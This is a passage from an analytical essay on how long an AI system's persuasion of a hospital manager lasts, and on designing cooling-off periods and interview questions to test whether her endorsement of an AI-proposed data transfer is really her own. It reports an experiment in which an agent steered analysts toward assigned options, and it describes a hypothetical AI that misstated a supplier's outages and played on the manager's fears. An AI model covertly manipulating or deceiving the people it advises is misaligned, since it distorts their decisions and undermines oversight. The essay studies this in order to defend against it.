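An experiment at Anthropic measured an AI agent's immediate influence on people's choices, but not how long that influence lasted. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, 50 professional analysts used the agent to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent could argue for that option but not distort the data.

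The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, whereas a harmless agent would have matched their choice about half the time. Those who initially preferred the other option switched in 60% of cases. Most analysts (77%) used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% openly credited it. Afterwards, 52% thought the final recommendation was more their own work than the agent's. The agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced the others.

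The agent influenced the final decision less. When it recommended expanding the programme, 54% of analysts wanted to expand, compared with 36% when it recommended against. The researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences, so an ordinary assistant may have less influence. Even so, the analysts were experts doing their own kind of work, and many of them adopted the agent's view as their own.

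It is also unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Suppose the manager discusses suppliers with the AI once a month, each conversation moves her by 12.9 points, and the effects fade as in the last column of the table. A month after a single conversation, she would be about 5 points from where she would have been without the AI. If the effects added together, then after a year of monthly conversations she would be about 35 points away a month after the latest one. This is almost certainly too high, because opinions can only move so far and repeating an argument adds less each time. But it shows why slow fading matters more for someone who talks to the AI often.

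Kalla's result is some evidence against this kind of build-up, at least for hints. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future work. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which people discussed the same topic with an AI over four weeks, should help answer it.

For now, the hospital should assume that persuasion fades more slowly among its own staff than the published rates suggest. If the AI argues for the transfer again during the 30 days, the period should start over, because the studies measured time since the last conversation the researchers arranged.

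### Choosing the delay

A cooling-off period of a few days is too short. Teng and colleagues cite earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions disappeared within three days, but no effect vanished that quickly in any of the AI studies. Most effects largely remained after one to two weeks, so even the 14 days that EU shoppers get would probably be too few. The effects faded most clearly at four to five weeks, so 30 days is a reasonable minimum.

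To see how much a longer wait helps, suppose managers let a plan stand if they rate it at least 55 out of 100, and talking to the AI adds 12.9 points to their rating. The AI then changes the decision of every manager who would have rated the plan between about 42 and 55 on her own. After a month, about 5 points of influence are left, so managers whose own ratings are between 50 and 55 will still endorse the decision and the rest will repudiate it. If their own ratings are spread evenly, 61 of every 100 managers whose decision the AI changed will repudiate it after one month, and about 4 more will after a second.

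In the earlier example, holding the transfer cost 50,000 a month and a regretted transfer cost 800,000. The first month of holding is worth paying for if the AI changes more than about one decision in ten. A second month would save only about 34,000 on average even if the AI changed every decision, which is less than it costs. These sums count only the fading of the AI's influence. They leave out what the debriefing corrects and the effects of having made a choice, some of which don't fade.

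Limiting the AI at the start may do more than a longer wait. Holding it to short, slow replies cut its effect by 4.2 points in the debating experiments. If the remaining 8.7 points faded in the usual way, about 3.4 would be left after a month. An unrestricted AI's influence would take more than four months to fall to that level. But the manager would also get fewer facts, and she needs some of them to judge the plan. The hospital could limit how much the AI argues in the chat and give her the original contracts and service logs to read.

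The hospital should ask for her view more than once:

1. After she has read the notice but before she talks to the AI, she rates the plan from 0 to 100.
2. When the 48 hours end, she rates it again. The difference gives a rough idea of how far the conversation moved her.
3. On day 30 she gives the verdict that decides whether a held transfer goes ahead.
4. After six months she gives another, which holds nothing up.

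An endorsement on day 30 could come from a settled view or from an influence that is still wearing off. Asking again later helps to tell which. Suppose that 85% of managers who talked to the AI endorse their decisions on day 30 and 70% do after six months, while the comparison group stays at 85%. The drop probably comes from the AI's influence wearing off, which would mean that some of the day-30 endorsements came too early. If both groups fall to 70%, the more likely cause is something that affected both, such as a bad winter with the new supplier.

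Asking more than once can bias the later answers, because a manager who said yes on day 30 may say yes in month six just to be consistent. The hospital can check for this by choosing some low-stakes decisions at random and asking about them only after six months. If those managers repudiate their decisions more often than managers who were also asked on day 30, the earlier question made managers less likely to change their answers.

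The hospital can't expect to measure precisely how fast the AI's influence fades among its own managers. With 2,782 people, Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate the remaining effect to within about 1.5 points either way. The hospital tests 120 managers in half a year, so its margin would be about 7 points, more than the whole influence likely to remain on day 30. It should base its delay on the large studies and use its own records to look for bigger problems, such as a group of managers who still repeat the AI's figures six months later.

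## How having chosen makes people endorse the choice

Suppose the auditor has corrected every false claim and the AI's persuasion has worn off completely. The hospital manager still differs from someone who never talked to the AI, because she has already let the transfer stand. People tend to approve of a choice later because they made it, an effect called entrenchment. This happens to people who chose freely as well as to people whom an AI manipulated, so it can produce an endorsement whether or not the choice was free.

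The manager might misremember the two suppliers, play down the plan's drawbacks because they make her uncomfortable, or infer from her own silence that she must have liked the plan. These can happen together, but they need different remedies.

### Misremembering the options

Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to remember a chosen option as better than it was and a rejected one as worse. Mather, Shafir and Johnson, in *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), had students choose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates, each with a list of good and bad features. After 5 to 45 minutes of other tasks, the students saw the features again, shuffled and mixed with some new ones. They said which option each feature had belonged to, or that it was new.

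Their answers favoured the option they had chosen, by an average of 0.22 to 0.44 standard deviations depending on the scenario. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary.) The bias was stronger for good features than for bad ones. In one roommate scenario, students credited the person they chose with pleasant traits that had belonged to neither person. Reading one description more carefully can't explain those errors, so at least part of the distortion arose when students tried to remember.

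The manager could make the same kind of mistake. If the old supplier encrypts its backups and the new one doesn't, she may remember it the other way round. Mather and colleagues tested people within the hour, so their results don't show how large the bias would be after a month. The hospital can test her memory on day 30 by giving her a dozen facts and asking which supplier each one describes. If her mistakes mostly favour the new supplier, she should reread the original documents before giving her verdict.

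### Justifying the choice, or inferring a reason for it

A manager can remember all the facts correctly and still change how much weight she gives them. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts clash with each other or with what they have done, and they try to reduce the discomfort. A manager who has just sent records to a supplier without encrypted backups would be uncomfortable thinking about that missing feature. She can't easily undo the decision, but she can decide that encryption matters less than she used to think. The theory predicts more of this when the choice was close, because the rejected option then has more in its favour.

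In the 1960s, Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that depends less on emotion. According to his self-perception theory, people who are unsure what they like infer it from their own behavior, much as they would infer a stranger's preferences. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices a shampoo she has bought before. She has forgotten that she was in a rush that day or that the shop had a promotion, so she assumes she had a good reason and buys it again.

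The manager can reason the same way. She knows she is careful, so she may conclude that if she let the transfer stand, it must have been a sensible plan. In her case, the overlooked influence is the AI's persuasion rather than a forgotten promotion.

A debriefing should help with this mistake, since it reminds her of another reason she kept quiet. It may do less to reduce dissonance and could conceivably increase it, because learning that the old supplier had 4 outages rather than 11 gives her more to justify.

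### Rate, choose, rate again

Self-justification and self-perception both predict choice-induced preference change, meaning that the act of choosing changes what a person prefers. Jack Brehm introduced the standard way to test for it, the free-choice experiment, in 1956. It has three stages:

1. People rate a set of items, such as music albums.
2. They choose between two albums that they rated about equally.
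3. They rate all the albums again.

The experimenter then adds the rise in the chosen album's rating to the fall in the rejected album's. If the chosen album goes from 7 to 8 and the rejected one from 7 to 6, the "spread" is 2. For half a century psychologists kept finding a positive spread and took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), proved that the experiment would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed, as long as ratings contain some random error and people tend to choose what they like.

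For example, suppose 100 people each give albums A and B a 7. In truth, half of them like A at 6 and B at 8, and the other half like A at 8 and B at 6. The two albums tied only because each first rating was off by a point. Everyone now chooses the album they really prefer. When they rate the albums again, their errors average out, so the chosen album gets an 8 and the rejected one a 6:

| | First rating | True liking throughout | Average second rating |
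|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen album | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Rejected album | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The spread is 2, although choosing changed nobody's mind. The choices only revealed which album each person already preferred. If the experimenter had ignored the choices and tracked album A, its average rating would have stayed at 7.

Chen and Risen confirmed this by having some people rate the items twice and choose only afterwards. Their ratings still spread apart, even though they had not yet chosen. To measure the effect of choosing, an experimenter has to subtract the spread in this group from the spread among people who chose after the first rating and before the second. In Chen and Risen's first experiment, no significant effect remained after this correction. When they made the choice more meaningful, the remaining effect fell just short of statistical significance.

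The hospital could easily make the original mistake, because it asks managers to rate each plan at the end of the 48 hours and again later. Suppose 20 managers rate a plan at 55, then ten let it stand and ten stop it. A month later, those who let it stand rate it at 60 on average, and those who stopped it rate it at 50. The two groups may have disagreed about the plan from the start, even though the gap looks like entrenchment.

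### What is left after the correction

*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) pooled four studies that had dealt with the problem and found an effect of choice on preference of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier review of uncorrected studies had put the effect at 0.61.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 later corrected experiments with 2,191 participants in total. They estimated the effect at 0.40, with a plausible range of 0.32 to 0.49, and found no evidence that publication bias explained it. So choosing does seem to change preferences by a moderate amount.

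How long the change lasts is much less certain. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), Sharot, Fleming and colleagues had students in London rate 80 holiday destinations and then choose between pairs of them. After choosing between two destinations they had rated equally, students gave the chosen one a higher rating both a few minutes later and about three years later.

In a second group, a computer picked the destinations at random, and the students just pressed the button that matched its pick. Their ratings did not move towards the computer's choices, either straight away or two and a half years later.

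These long-term results come from only nine people in each group. Izuma and Murayama also doubt that the comparison was fair. To correct for the problem that Chen and Risen identified, Sharot and colleagues had the second group make their own choices at the end, years after the first group had made theirs, so the two sets of choices may have contained different amounts of random error. Sharot and colleagues also did not report that the long-term change was significantly larger in the first group than in the second. The study shows that a lasting effect is possible, but it is not strong enough evidence to base a cooling-off period on.

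The students also never went on the holidays. Sharot and colleagues mention an earlier study of business school graduates, which suggested that people overrate a chosen option less once they have experienced it but keep underrating the one they turned down. The manager may become more realistic about the new supplier after dealing with it for six months, although people also tend to approve of a change once it takes effect. She won't have dealings with the old supplier to remind her what it was like, so she may keep underrating it.

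### A null result with real money

Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether choosing something is enough to make people prefer it. They gave British adults pairs of lotteries that could pay real money. In the first stage, each person chose between a target lottery and one that was obviously worse or obviously better, for instance with the same odds but a top prize 20 pence lower or higher. This let the researchers control who chose the target and who rejected it without deceiving anyone. In the second stage, everyone chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither obviously better nor obviously worse.

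Among the 586 people who had always taken the better lottery in the first stage, the earlier choice made almost no difference. Those who had chosen the targets picked them in an average of 6.05 of 8 later choices, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them.

This is good evidence that making a choice doesn't always strengthen people's preference for what they chose. But people who turn down an obviously worse lottery have nothing to justify, and with the odds and prizes on the screen, they have little need to infer their preferences from their earlier choices. The manager gave up real advantages of the old supplier, and she can't look up how good a plan is as she could a prize. Her choice is closer to picking a holiday than to picking a lottery, so the null result gives the hospital only limited reassurance that her endorsement didn't come from having chosen.

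### The effect of writing down the reasons

Dissonance researchers have also relied heavily on "induced compliance", in which an experimenter gets people to argue for something they oppose. In theory, people who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they argued, so their attitudes should shift toward that position more than the attitudes of people who had no choice.

If that were right, it would help the hospital, because managers who felt pushed into their decisions would defend them less. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruiting 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Two groups of students spent up to five minutes writing arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually a tuition increase. The experimenters reminded one group that they were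 free to refuse and simply told the other to start. A third group wrote about other policies.

The reminder made those students feel much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their attitudes afterwards (an effect of −0.03 standard deviations). Writing the arguments did affect attitudes. Students who had argued for the policy under free choice were 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who had written about something else.

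It is hard to say which mechanism was responsible. Arguing for the unpopular policy made students more uncomfortable, which dissonance theory predicts and self-perception alone wouldn't explain. But among students who had been free to refuse, the most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the policy, which is odd if discomfort drives the change in attitude. Perhaps students were simply persuaded by their own arguments. Vaidis and colleagues take this possibility seriously but don't think their experiment can settle the question.

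Critics replied that the students without the reminder had still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer that nine earlier studies, which researchers had interpreted as support for dissonance theory, reported even higher perceived freedom in their low-choice groups. They agree that their result doesn't refute the theory. But their experiment had more than a thousand people in each condition, while most of the earlier ones had fewer than 25, so it is stronger evidence about the effect of feeling free.

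One group of critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer while arguing for the policy changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues point out that strong opponents of the policy may have felt less free and also been harder to persuade, in which case the feeling of freedom didn't cause the change.

Writing arguments seems to persuade the writer, which is a problem for the hospital because the test requires the manager to write down why she is letting the transfer stand. Her note is the best record of her decision, but writing it may also make her more likely to endorse the decision a month later.

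A safer note would list the facts she relied on and the strongest reason for stopping the transfer, so that she doesn't spend ten minutes building a case for one side. None of these experiments tested a note like that. The hospital could try it on a random half of its low-stakes decisions and ask for a one-line confirmation on the rest. With 60 decisions of each kind, it could measure the difference in endorsement rates only to within about 13 percentage points, so it would detect only a large effect.

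### Defending answers they never gave

People will even defend choices they didn't make. In the original "choice blindness" experiment, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes presented the other face as the one the person had chosen. Many people didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

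In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues used the same trick on political opinions. People in Sweden used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 0 to 100. One was that the state should take schools back from local councils. The tablet secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. An experimenter then went over those two answers and two unchanged ones with the person.

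Half the participants had to read out their answers and say whether they agreed or disagreed, and the other half also had to explain why. Everyone could correct an answer at any time, but across two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, they left about half of the altered answers uncorrected.

They then rated the same statements again on paper, a few minutes later and about a week later. The table gives the share of these later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer:

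| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that people accepted | 73% and 67% | 41% and 47% |
| Altered answers that people corrected | 10% and 6% | 10% and 8% |
| Unaltered answers | 11% and 13% | 12% and 17% |

(The first figure in each pair is from the first experiment and the second from the second.)

The top row overstates the effect of the trick, because people were more likely to accept a false answer if they hadn't been confident of the original one, and such people might have changed their minds anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. On that comparison, the false feedback moved opinions by about 12 or 13 points after a few minutes, and by 5 to 7 points a week later.

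Explaining a false answer seemed to make its effect more lasting. Strandberg and colleagues' estimates from both experiments combined imply that, a week after accepting an altered answer, people were about 10 points from their original view if they had only read the answer out, and about 20 points if they had also argued for it. This comparison has a similar weakness, because it leaves out everyone who noticed the trick. When they counted all the altered answers, asking for reasons made no significant difference. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who argued for longer didn't shift significantly more either. So the extra effect of arguing is plausible, particularly given the tuition experiment, but less certain than the effect of the false feedback.

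The participants didn't learn about the trick until the week was over, so the study doesn't show whether a shift would survive a debriefing. It does show that a persuasive defence is weak evidence of a free choice. If the manager gives three excellent reasons on day 30 for having let the transfer stand, they may have been her reasons at the time or she may have thought of them since, and she probably can't tell which.

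The manager's memory of her decision may also depend on who tells her what she decided. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather falsely reminded some people that they had chosen an option they had rejected. Those people's memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen. If the AI's minutes record that the manager "approved the transfer on security grounds", when she only said that she wouldn't object, she may come to remember a firmer decision and a better reason. A note in her own words helps guard against this, which is one argument for keeping it even though writing it may entrench her view.

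### Whether letting something happen counts as choosing

In most of these experiments people actively picked something, but the manager let someone else's plan go ahead. Mather and colleagues came a little closer to her situation when they asked 207 students to cross out the roommate they didn't want, though crossing out a name is also an action. The students' memories still favoured the roommate they hadn't crossed out, by 0.28 standard deviations. That was less than the 0.44 among students who circled the roommate they wanted, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

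The holiday experiment suggests a limit to this effect, because students who merely pressed the button for the computer's choice did not come to prefer it. The manager is somewhere between them and the students who chose for themselves, since the AI selected the new supplier but she could have stopped the move. How strongly she comes to endorse the transfer may depend on whether she sees it as her decision or the AI's. Confirming that she knows she can stop it, and having her sign a note, should make it feel more like hers. The hospital needs both steps to show that she made a decision at all, so it can't entirely avoid strengthening her endorsement.

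Research on regret also suggests that managers will at first look favorably on having stayed silent. In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors who had missed the same gain, one by switching shares and the other by deciding not to switch. Almost everyone they asked thought the one who had switched would feel worse. A manager whose silence turned out badly may therefore blame herself less than one who stopped a transfer and regretted it. This should increase endorsements on day 30, but if she also feels less responsible for the result, she has less need to justify her choice, which could reduce them.

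The pattern can reverse over time. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec reported in 1994 that when people look back over their lives, they tend to regret things they failed to do more than things they did. So some managers who endorse their silence on day 30 may regret it much later. Six months may not be long enough for this to happen, since Gilovich and Medvec compared recent events with whole lifetimes.

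An earlier bad result can also affect which choice people expect someone to regret. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found in 2002 that when a football team loses twice in a row, people expect its coach to regret leaving the team unchanged after the first loss more than changing it. If the AI's last transfer had gone wrong, the manager would find it harder to excuse her silence about this one.

Inaction can also make later action less likely. In 1995 Orit Tykocinski, Thane Pittman and Erin Tuttle called this inaction inertia. People who had missed a much better offer were less willing to accept a later one than people who had missed a slightly better offer, even though the later offer was still worth having. One explanation is that accepting it would remind them of what they had missed.

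During the 48 hours, the manager could have stopped the transfer for free, but if the records have moved by day 30, moving them back might cost 100,000. She may then say that the transfer should stand, partly because reversing it would force her to admit that she could have avoided the bill. If the hospital has held the transfer, stopping it is still almost as easy as it was at the start, so inertia should be much weaker. This is another reason to hold the action where the hospital can.

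### Why waiting may not help

These mechanisms can operate even if the original choice was not free. They depend mostly on what the manager believes she chose and what she has said in defence of it. Henkel and Mather's participants remembered options more favourably when they wrongly believed they had chosen them. The students who wrote in favour of higher fees came to view the fees more favourably, whether or not anyone had reminded them that they could refuse to write.

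If the AI bullies the manager so clumsily that she notices, she can explain her silence by the bullying and needn't conclude that she liked the plan. A skilful AI leaves her feeling that she made up her own mind, so she has as much reason to defend the decision as a manager who really did.

The AI is also most likely to change the minds of managers who were nearly undecided. If dissonance theory is right that people justify close decisions the most, entrenchment would be strongest among these managers, who are the people the test is supposed to identify.

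To see what this does to the cooling-off period, take the earlier example in which managers let a plan stand if they rate it at least 55 out of 100, and talking to the AI adds 12.9 points. Consider only the managers whose decisions the AI changed, and assume as before that their own ratings are spread evenly and that the debriefing corrects nothing. Now suppose that having let the plan stand adds another 4 points, which never fade. (That is roughly what an effect of 0.40 would amount to if managers' ratings had a standard deviation of 10.)

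| Months since the conversation | Still endorse, with fading persuasion alone | Still endorse, with 4 lasting points added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 70% |
| 6 | 22% | 53% |
| 10 | 14% | 45% |

The share in the last column never falls below 31%, however long the hospital waits. In this simple model, every manager who would have let the plan stand without the AI endorses it on day 30. If persuasion is the only influence, these managers are therefore 2.6 times as likely to endorse it as managers whose decision the AI changed. Adding entrenchment reduces that ratio to 1.4.

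Assuming that those 4 points never fade is pessimistic. The shift in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments shrank by around half within a week, and the small holiday study is the only evidence that such an effect can last for years. But time could also strengthen entrenchment. Each time a colleague asks the manager why the hospital changed suppliers, she has to argue for the transfer again, and the longer the wait before she is asked for her verdict, the more often this happens.

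## How to put the question

The manager still has a stake in her own decision after the wait, but a careful interviewer can reduce its influence on her answer. "Do you stand by it?" is a poor opening question because it invites her to judge the decision by its outcome and by what she remembers thinking a month ago.

### Start from the record

People can misremember an event because of something they wrongly believe they said about it. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping. The viewers rated how far they agreed with 20 statements about it, such as that the older kidnapper wore glasses. As in other choice-blindness experiments, the experimenters secretly altered three of each person's answers and then asked them to explain those answers. People corrected 61% of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their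 own.

Immediately afterwards, they answered new questions about the film. Their recollections had moved towards the alteration for 68% of the altered statements they had accepted, and had changed for only 19% of the unaltered statements.

As in the Swedish experiments on political opinions, the gap probably exaggerates the effect, because unsure people accept false answers more readily. The viewers had also just defended the altered answers and may have wanted to stay consistent. But even when people rejected an altered answer and marked the scale again, 64% of the new marks had shifted from the original towards the alteration, and only 17% matched the original.

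The interviewer should show the manager the chat log and the original documents rather than read her a summary of what she thought and ask whether it is right. The interviewer should withhold the manager's own ratings and note from the 48 hours until she has given a new rating, since otherwise she may just repeat the old number.

The sealed note also helps with hindsight bias, the feeling that one "knew it all along" (Roese and Vohs, 2012, *Hindsight Bias*). The bias can involve distorted memory, so if the transfer has failed, the manager may sincerely remember having had doubts. Her note can show whether she wrote any down.

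### A rating and a confidence level before any reasons

The interviewer should take the manager's rating before asking her to explain it. Arguing for an answer can make a person more committed to it, and Stille and colleagues' participants had all justified the altered answers before the memory test. Nobody knows how much of the distortion came from justifying them, but taking the rating first requires no extra work.

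Next she says how confident she is in the rating. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes an online survey that 3,106 people finished before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Most of them saw four of their answers again, two of which the website had moved to the opposite side of the scale. They rated their confidence in each answer and then said whether they would like to change it.

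People left 55% of the altered answers alone. Their average confidence in those was 74.2 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for unaltered answers of similar strength. Of the 816 people who left both altered answers alone, 60% were less confident in both of them than in either unaltered answer, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

Rieznik and colleagues think people detect the switch unconsciously. But the survey counted an alteration as noticed only if the person asked to change the answer, so some people may have sensed that something was off and not bothered to fix it. In either case, the hospital can use a confidence rating to pick up doubts that a yes or no would miss.

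The hospital can't learn anything about one manager from a gap as small as 6 points. It would have to compare groups, and collecting enough ratings would take a while. If managers' confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing 60 managers who talked to the AI with 60 who didn't would let the hospital estimate the difference only to within about 7 points. The AI also hasn't rewritten the manager's answer, so the Argentine result applies to her only by analogy.

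### Keep the outcome out of it

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked students to judge decisions whose results depended partly on luck. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Students who knew all this still rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded than when the man died, although they had been told to judge "the quality of thinking that went into it".

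Telling people to ignore the outcome is unlikely to fix this. In the first experiment, seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, and those seven showed the bias anyway. Four students thought they hadn't taken outcomes into account, but they had.

That experiment had only 20 participants, but the result has held up well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. The table gives the size of the bias in standard deviations.

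| Who decided on the operation | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| The physician | 0.53 | 1.10 |

The effects may be larger in the replication because the original students rated both outcomes, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The bias was 0.64 even among the 44 people who said the outcome probably or definitely shouldn't count. The hospital manager, like the physician, decided on behalf of her patients, so the larger figures may better indicate how colleagues would judge her.

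According to Lewis and Simmons (2020), people also show outcome bias when judging their own decisions, a case Baron and Hershey didn't test, and the bias can affect what they decide next. *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) cites a study that found the bias in doctors' judgments of their own diagnoses. In the paper's own survey of 181 doctors and medical students, senior doctors were less prone to it than students, though not immune.

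Even during a hold, when the transfer has no outcome yet, the manager can hear news about the old supplier. In Baron and Hershey's gambling experiment, people also judged a decision more favorably when the option the gambler had turned down would have lost. This effect was about half as large as the effect of the gambler's own result. If the old supplier has a major outage on day 20, letting the records go will look wiser than it was. The hospital can't keep public news from her, but it can withhold supplier performance reports until after the interview.

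### When she already knows how it went

If the records have moved, the manager has probably seen the results every day. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision from the point of view of the person who made it, at the time they made it. Here, that means giving the manager a file with no information from after the 48 hours.

The file should contain what someone could have found out at the time, including the correct figure of 4 outages and the new supplier's own record, and leave out everything that came to light later. If the interviewer asks only whether the decision was sensible given what she knew, her answer will show only that the deception worked, because she believed the old supplier had 11 outages and can truthfully say yes.

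The file should also record how risky the transfer looked in advance. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń told people about a farm owner who spent her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. In one version the river stayed low, and in the other a flood killed three people. Readers of the second version thought a flood had been more likely all along, and blamed her more, than readers of the first did.

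Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped only somewhat, and so did asking them to imagine other outcomes. Having an expert state the original probability worked best. So the manager's own estimate from day 2 won't protect her much, and the hospital should have an independent engineer estimate the risk of losing data before the transfer begins.

Seeing both outcomes side by side also reduced their effect on blame, from 0.70 to 0.49 standard deviations, and most people blamed the lucky and the unlucky owner equally. The interviewer can similarly ask the manager to rate her decision twice, once supposing that the transfer went well and once supposing that it failed. If her ratings are far apart, the interviewer can point this out and ask for a single rating of the decision itself.

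### Ask for a fresh decision with the default reversed

People easily approve of something that nobody is proposing to change. A harder question requires the manager to act. The hospital tells her that it will cancel the transfer, or send the records back if they have already moved, unless she orders otherwise. Tiredness and a reluctance to make a fuss then no longer count in the plan's favour, because doing nothing now stops it, whereas during the 48 hours doing nothing let it go ahead.

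*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) supports this. It proposes a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Suppose someone thinks that safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences. The test is to ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they reject both changes, they have to explain why the present level is the best available. If they can't, we should suspect status quo bias.

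This argument doesn't transfer directly to the hospital. It relies on intelligence having many possible levels, very few of which are better than the levels on either side. With only two suppliers, one may be better, and it isn't suspicious for the manager to think she already has the better one.

Bostrom and Ord's Double Reversal Test is closer. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a permanent treatment would exactly offset the loss. They think we should obviously take the treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise unless someone intervenes, and it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent that. If so, the higher level must be acceptable, and it is hard to see why raising intelligence was wrong in the first place.

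The example uses "status quo" to mean both the present state of things and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. On day 2, the old supplier had the records, but they would go to the new one if the manager did nothing. By day 30, if the records have moved, the new supplier is the status quo in both senses, so an ordinary question biases the manager towards endorsement in two ways. Reversing the default makes the bias towards doing nothing work against endorsement instead.

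People's preference for what they already have can be strong. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60% preferred what they had and 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58% preferred what they had and 6% preferred the reliable service.

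A reversed default has the opposite fault, because an indifferent or busy manager will let the transfer lapse. The interviewer therefore needs an explicit answer and shouldn't count silence as repudiation either. The hospital can measure the default's effect by assigning it at random for low-stakes decisions. If 90 of 100 managers keep a plan when doing nothing keeps it, and 65 of another 100 order it to continue when doing nothing cancels it, the default accounts for about 25 endorsements per 100 managers.

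If the records have already moved, the manager may order them to stay just to save the cost of moving them back. The interviewer can instead ask her to suppose that a fault returned the records to the old supplier last night, free of charge and with nothing lost, and then ask whether she would order the transfer again. Her answer is less serious because it has no consequences, but the cost of moving back no longer affects it.

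### Other ways to ask for a verdict

A rating from 0 to 100 picks up small shifts, and the hospital can compare it with the ratings the manager gave during the 48 hours. But a 60 doesn't show whether she would stop the plan, and she risks nothing by giving a generous rating.

"Would you do the same again?" is ambiguous, because the manager may answer from what she knows today or from what she knew then, and the interviewer can't tell which. Asking what a typical manager would do doesn't fully solve this, because knowing the outcome can affect that answer too. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, people who read that an operation had succeeded were slightly more likely to think that most people would choose it.

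The interviewer could also ask how much the hospital should pay to undo the transfer. The amount shows how strongly she objects, since a manager who would spend 60,000 of her own budget has clearly changed her mind. An answer of zero is harder to interpret. She may be content, have no budget left, or be attached to what she already has. In an experiment Bostrom and Ord describe, for example, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap.

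Asking the question in terms of money doesn't stop the outcome from influencing the answer either. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to let a classmate choose gambles for them. After the classmate won twice by luck, 18 students became more willing and 1 less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less willing.

The reversed order is the best of these for the main verdict because it requires a decision. It works well alongside a rating, which shows how close the decision was. The question about money is worth adding only if she wants to undo the transfer.

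### Ask separately about the influence

The manager should give her verdict on the decision before her view of how the AI treated her. Otherwise, any annoyance with the AI could affect the verdict.

Asking the manager how much the AI influenced her will reveal little, because people judge this badly. The interviewer should show her a particular passage, explain what the debriefing revealed about it, and ask whether she accepts it as a fair way to inform her. The passage might be one where the AI brought up a ward outage right after she said outages frightened her. It may also help to ask whether the AI should be allowed to talk to the next manager like that, because she has no past choice of her own to defend in that case.

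### The questions for the hospital

On day 30 the interviewer asks the following questions in this order. The comparison group gets the same ones, apart from question 7.

| | Question | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many outages did the old supplier have last year, and which supplier does each of these 12 facts describe? | Judging from false or distorted memories |
| | *The interviewer corrects any errors, reminds her what the AI got wrong or left out, and gives her the file as of day 2.* | |
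| 2 | Going only by this file, how good was the decision to let the transfer stand, from 0 to 100? (If she knows the outcome, she first rates it supposing success and then supposing failure.) | Judging the decision by its outcome, or arguing herself into a rating |
| 3 | How confident are you in that rating, from 0 to 100? | Treating a doubtful yes as a firm one |
| 4 | We will cancel the transfer unless you order it to continue. Do you? (If moving back would be expensive: suppose a fault returned the records for free. Would you order the transfer again?) | Endorsing the plan by doing nothing, or only to avoid the cost of reversing it |
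| 5 | If not, what is the most we should pay to undo it? | Confusing mild regret with a serious objection |
| 6 | Why did you let it stand at the time? (The interviewer then opens her note and compares.) | Mistaking reasons she has thought of since for the ones she had |
| 7 | Here is what the AI was doing in this passage. Did you realise that then, and do you accept it now? | Approving of an influence she doesn't know about |
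| 8 | Was letting the transfer stand your own decision? | Assuming that a decision she thinks was right was also her own |
| 9 | How do you feel about the way it has turned out? | Expressing her feelings about the result through the other answers |

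## How much an answer proves

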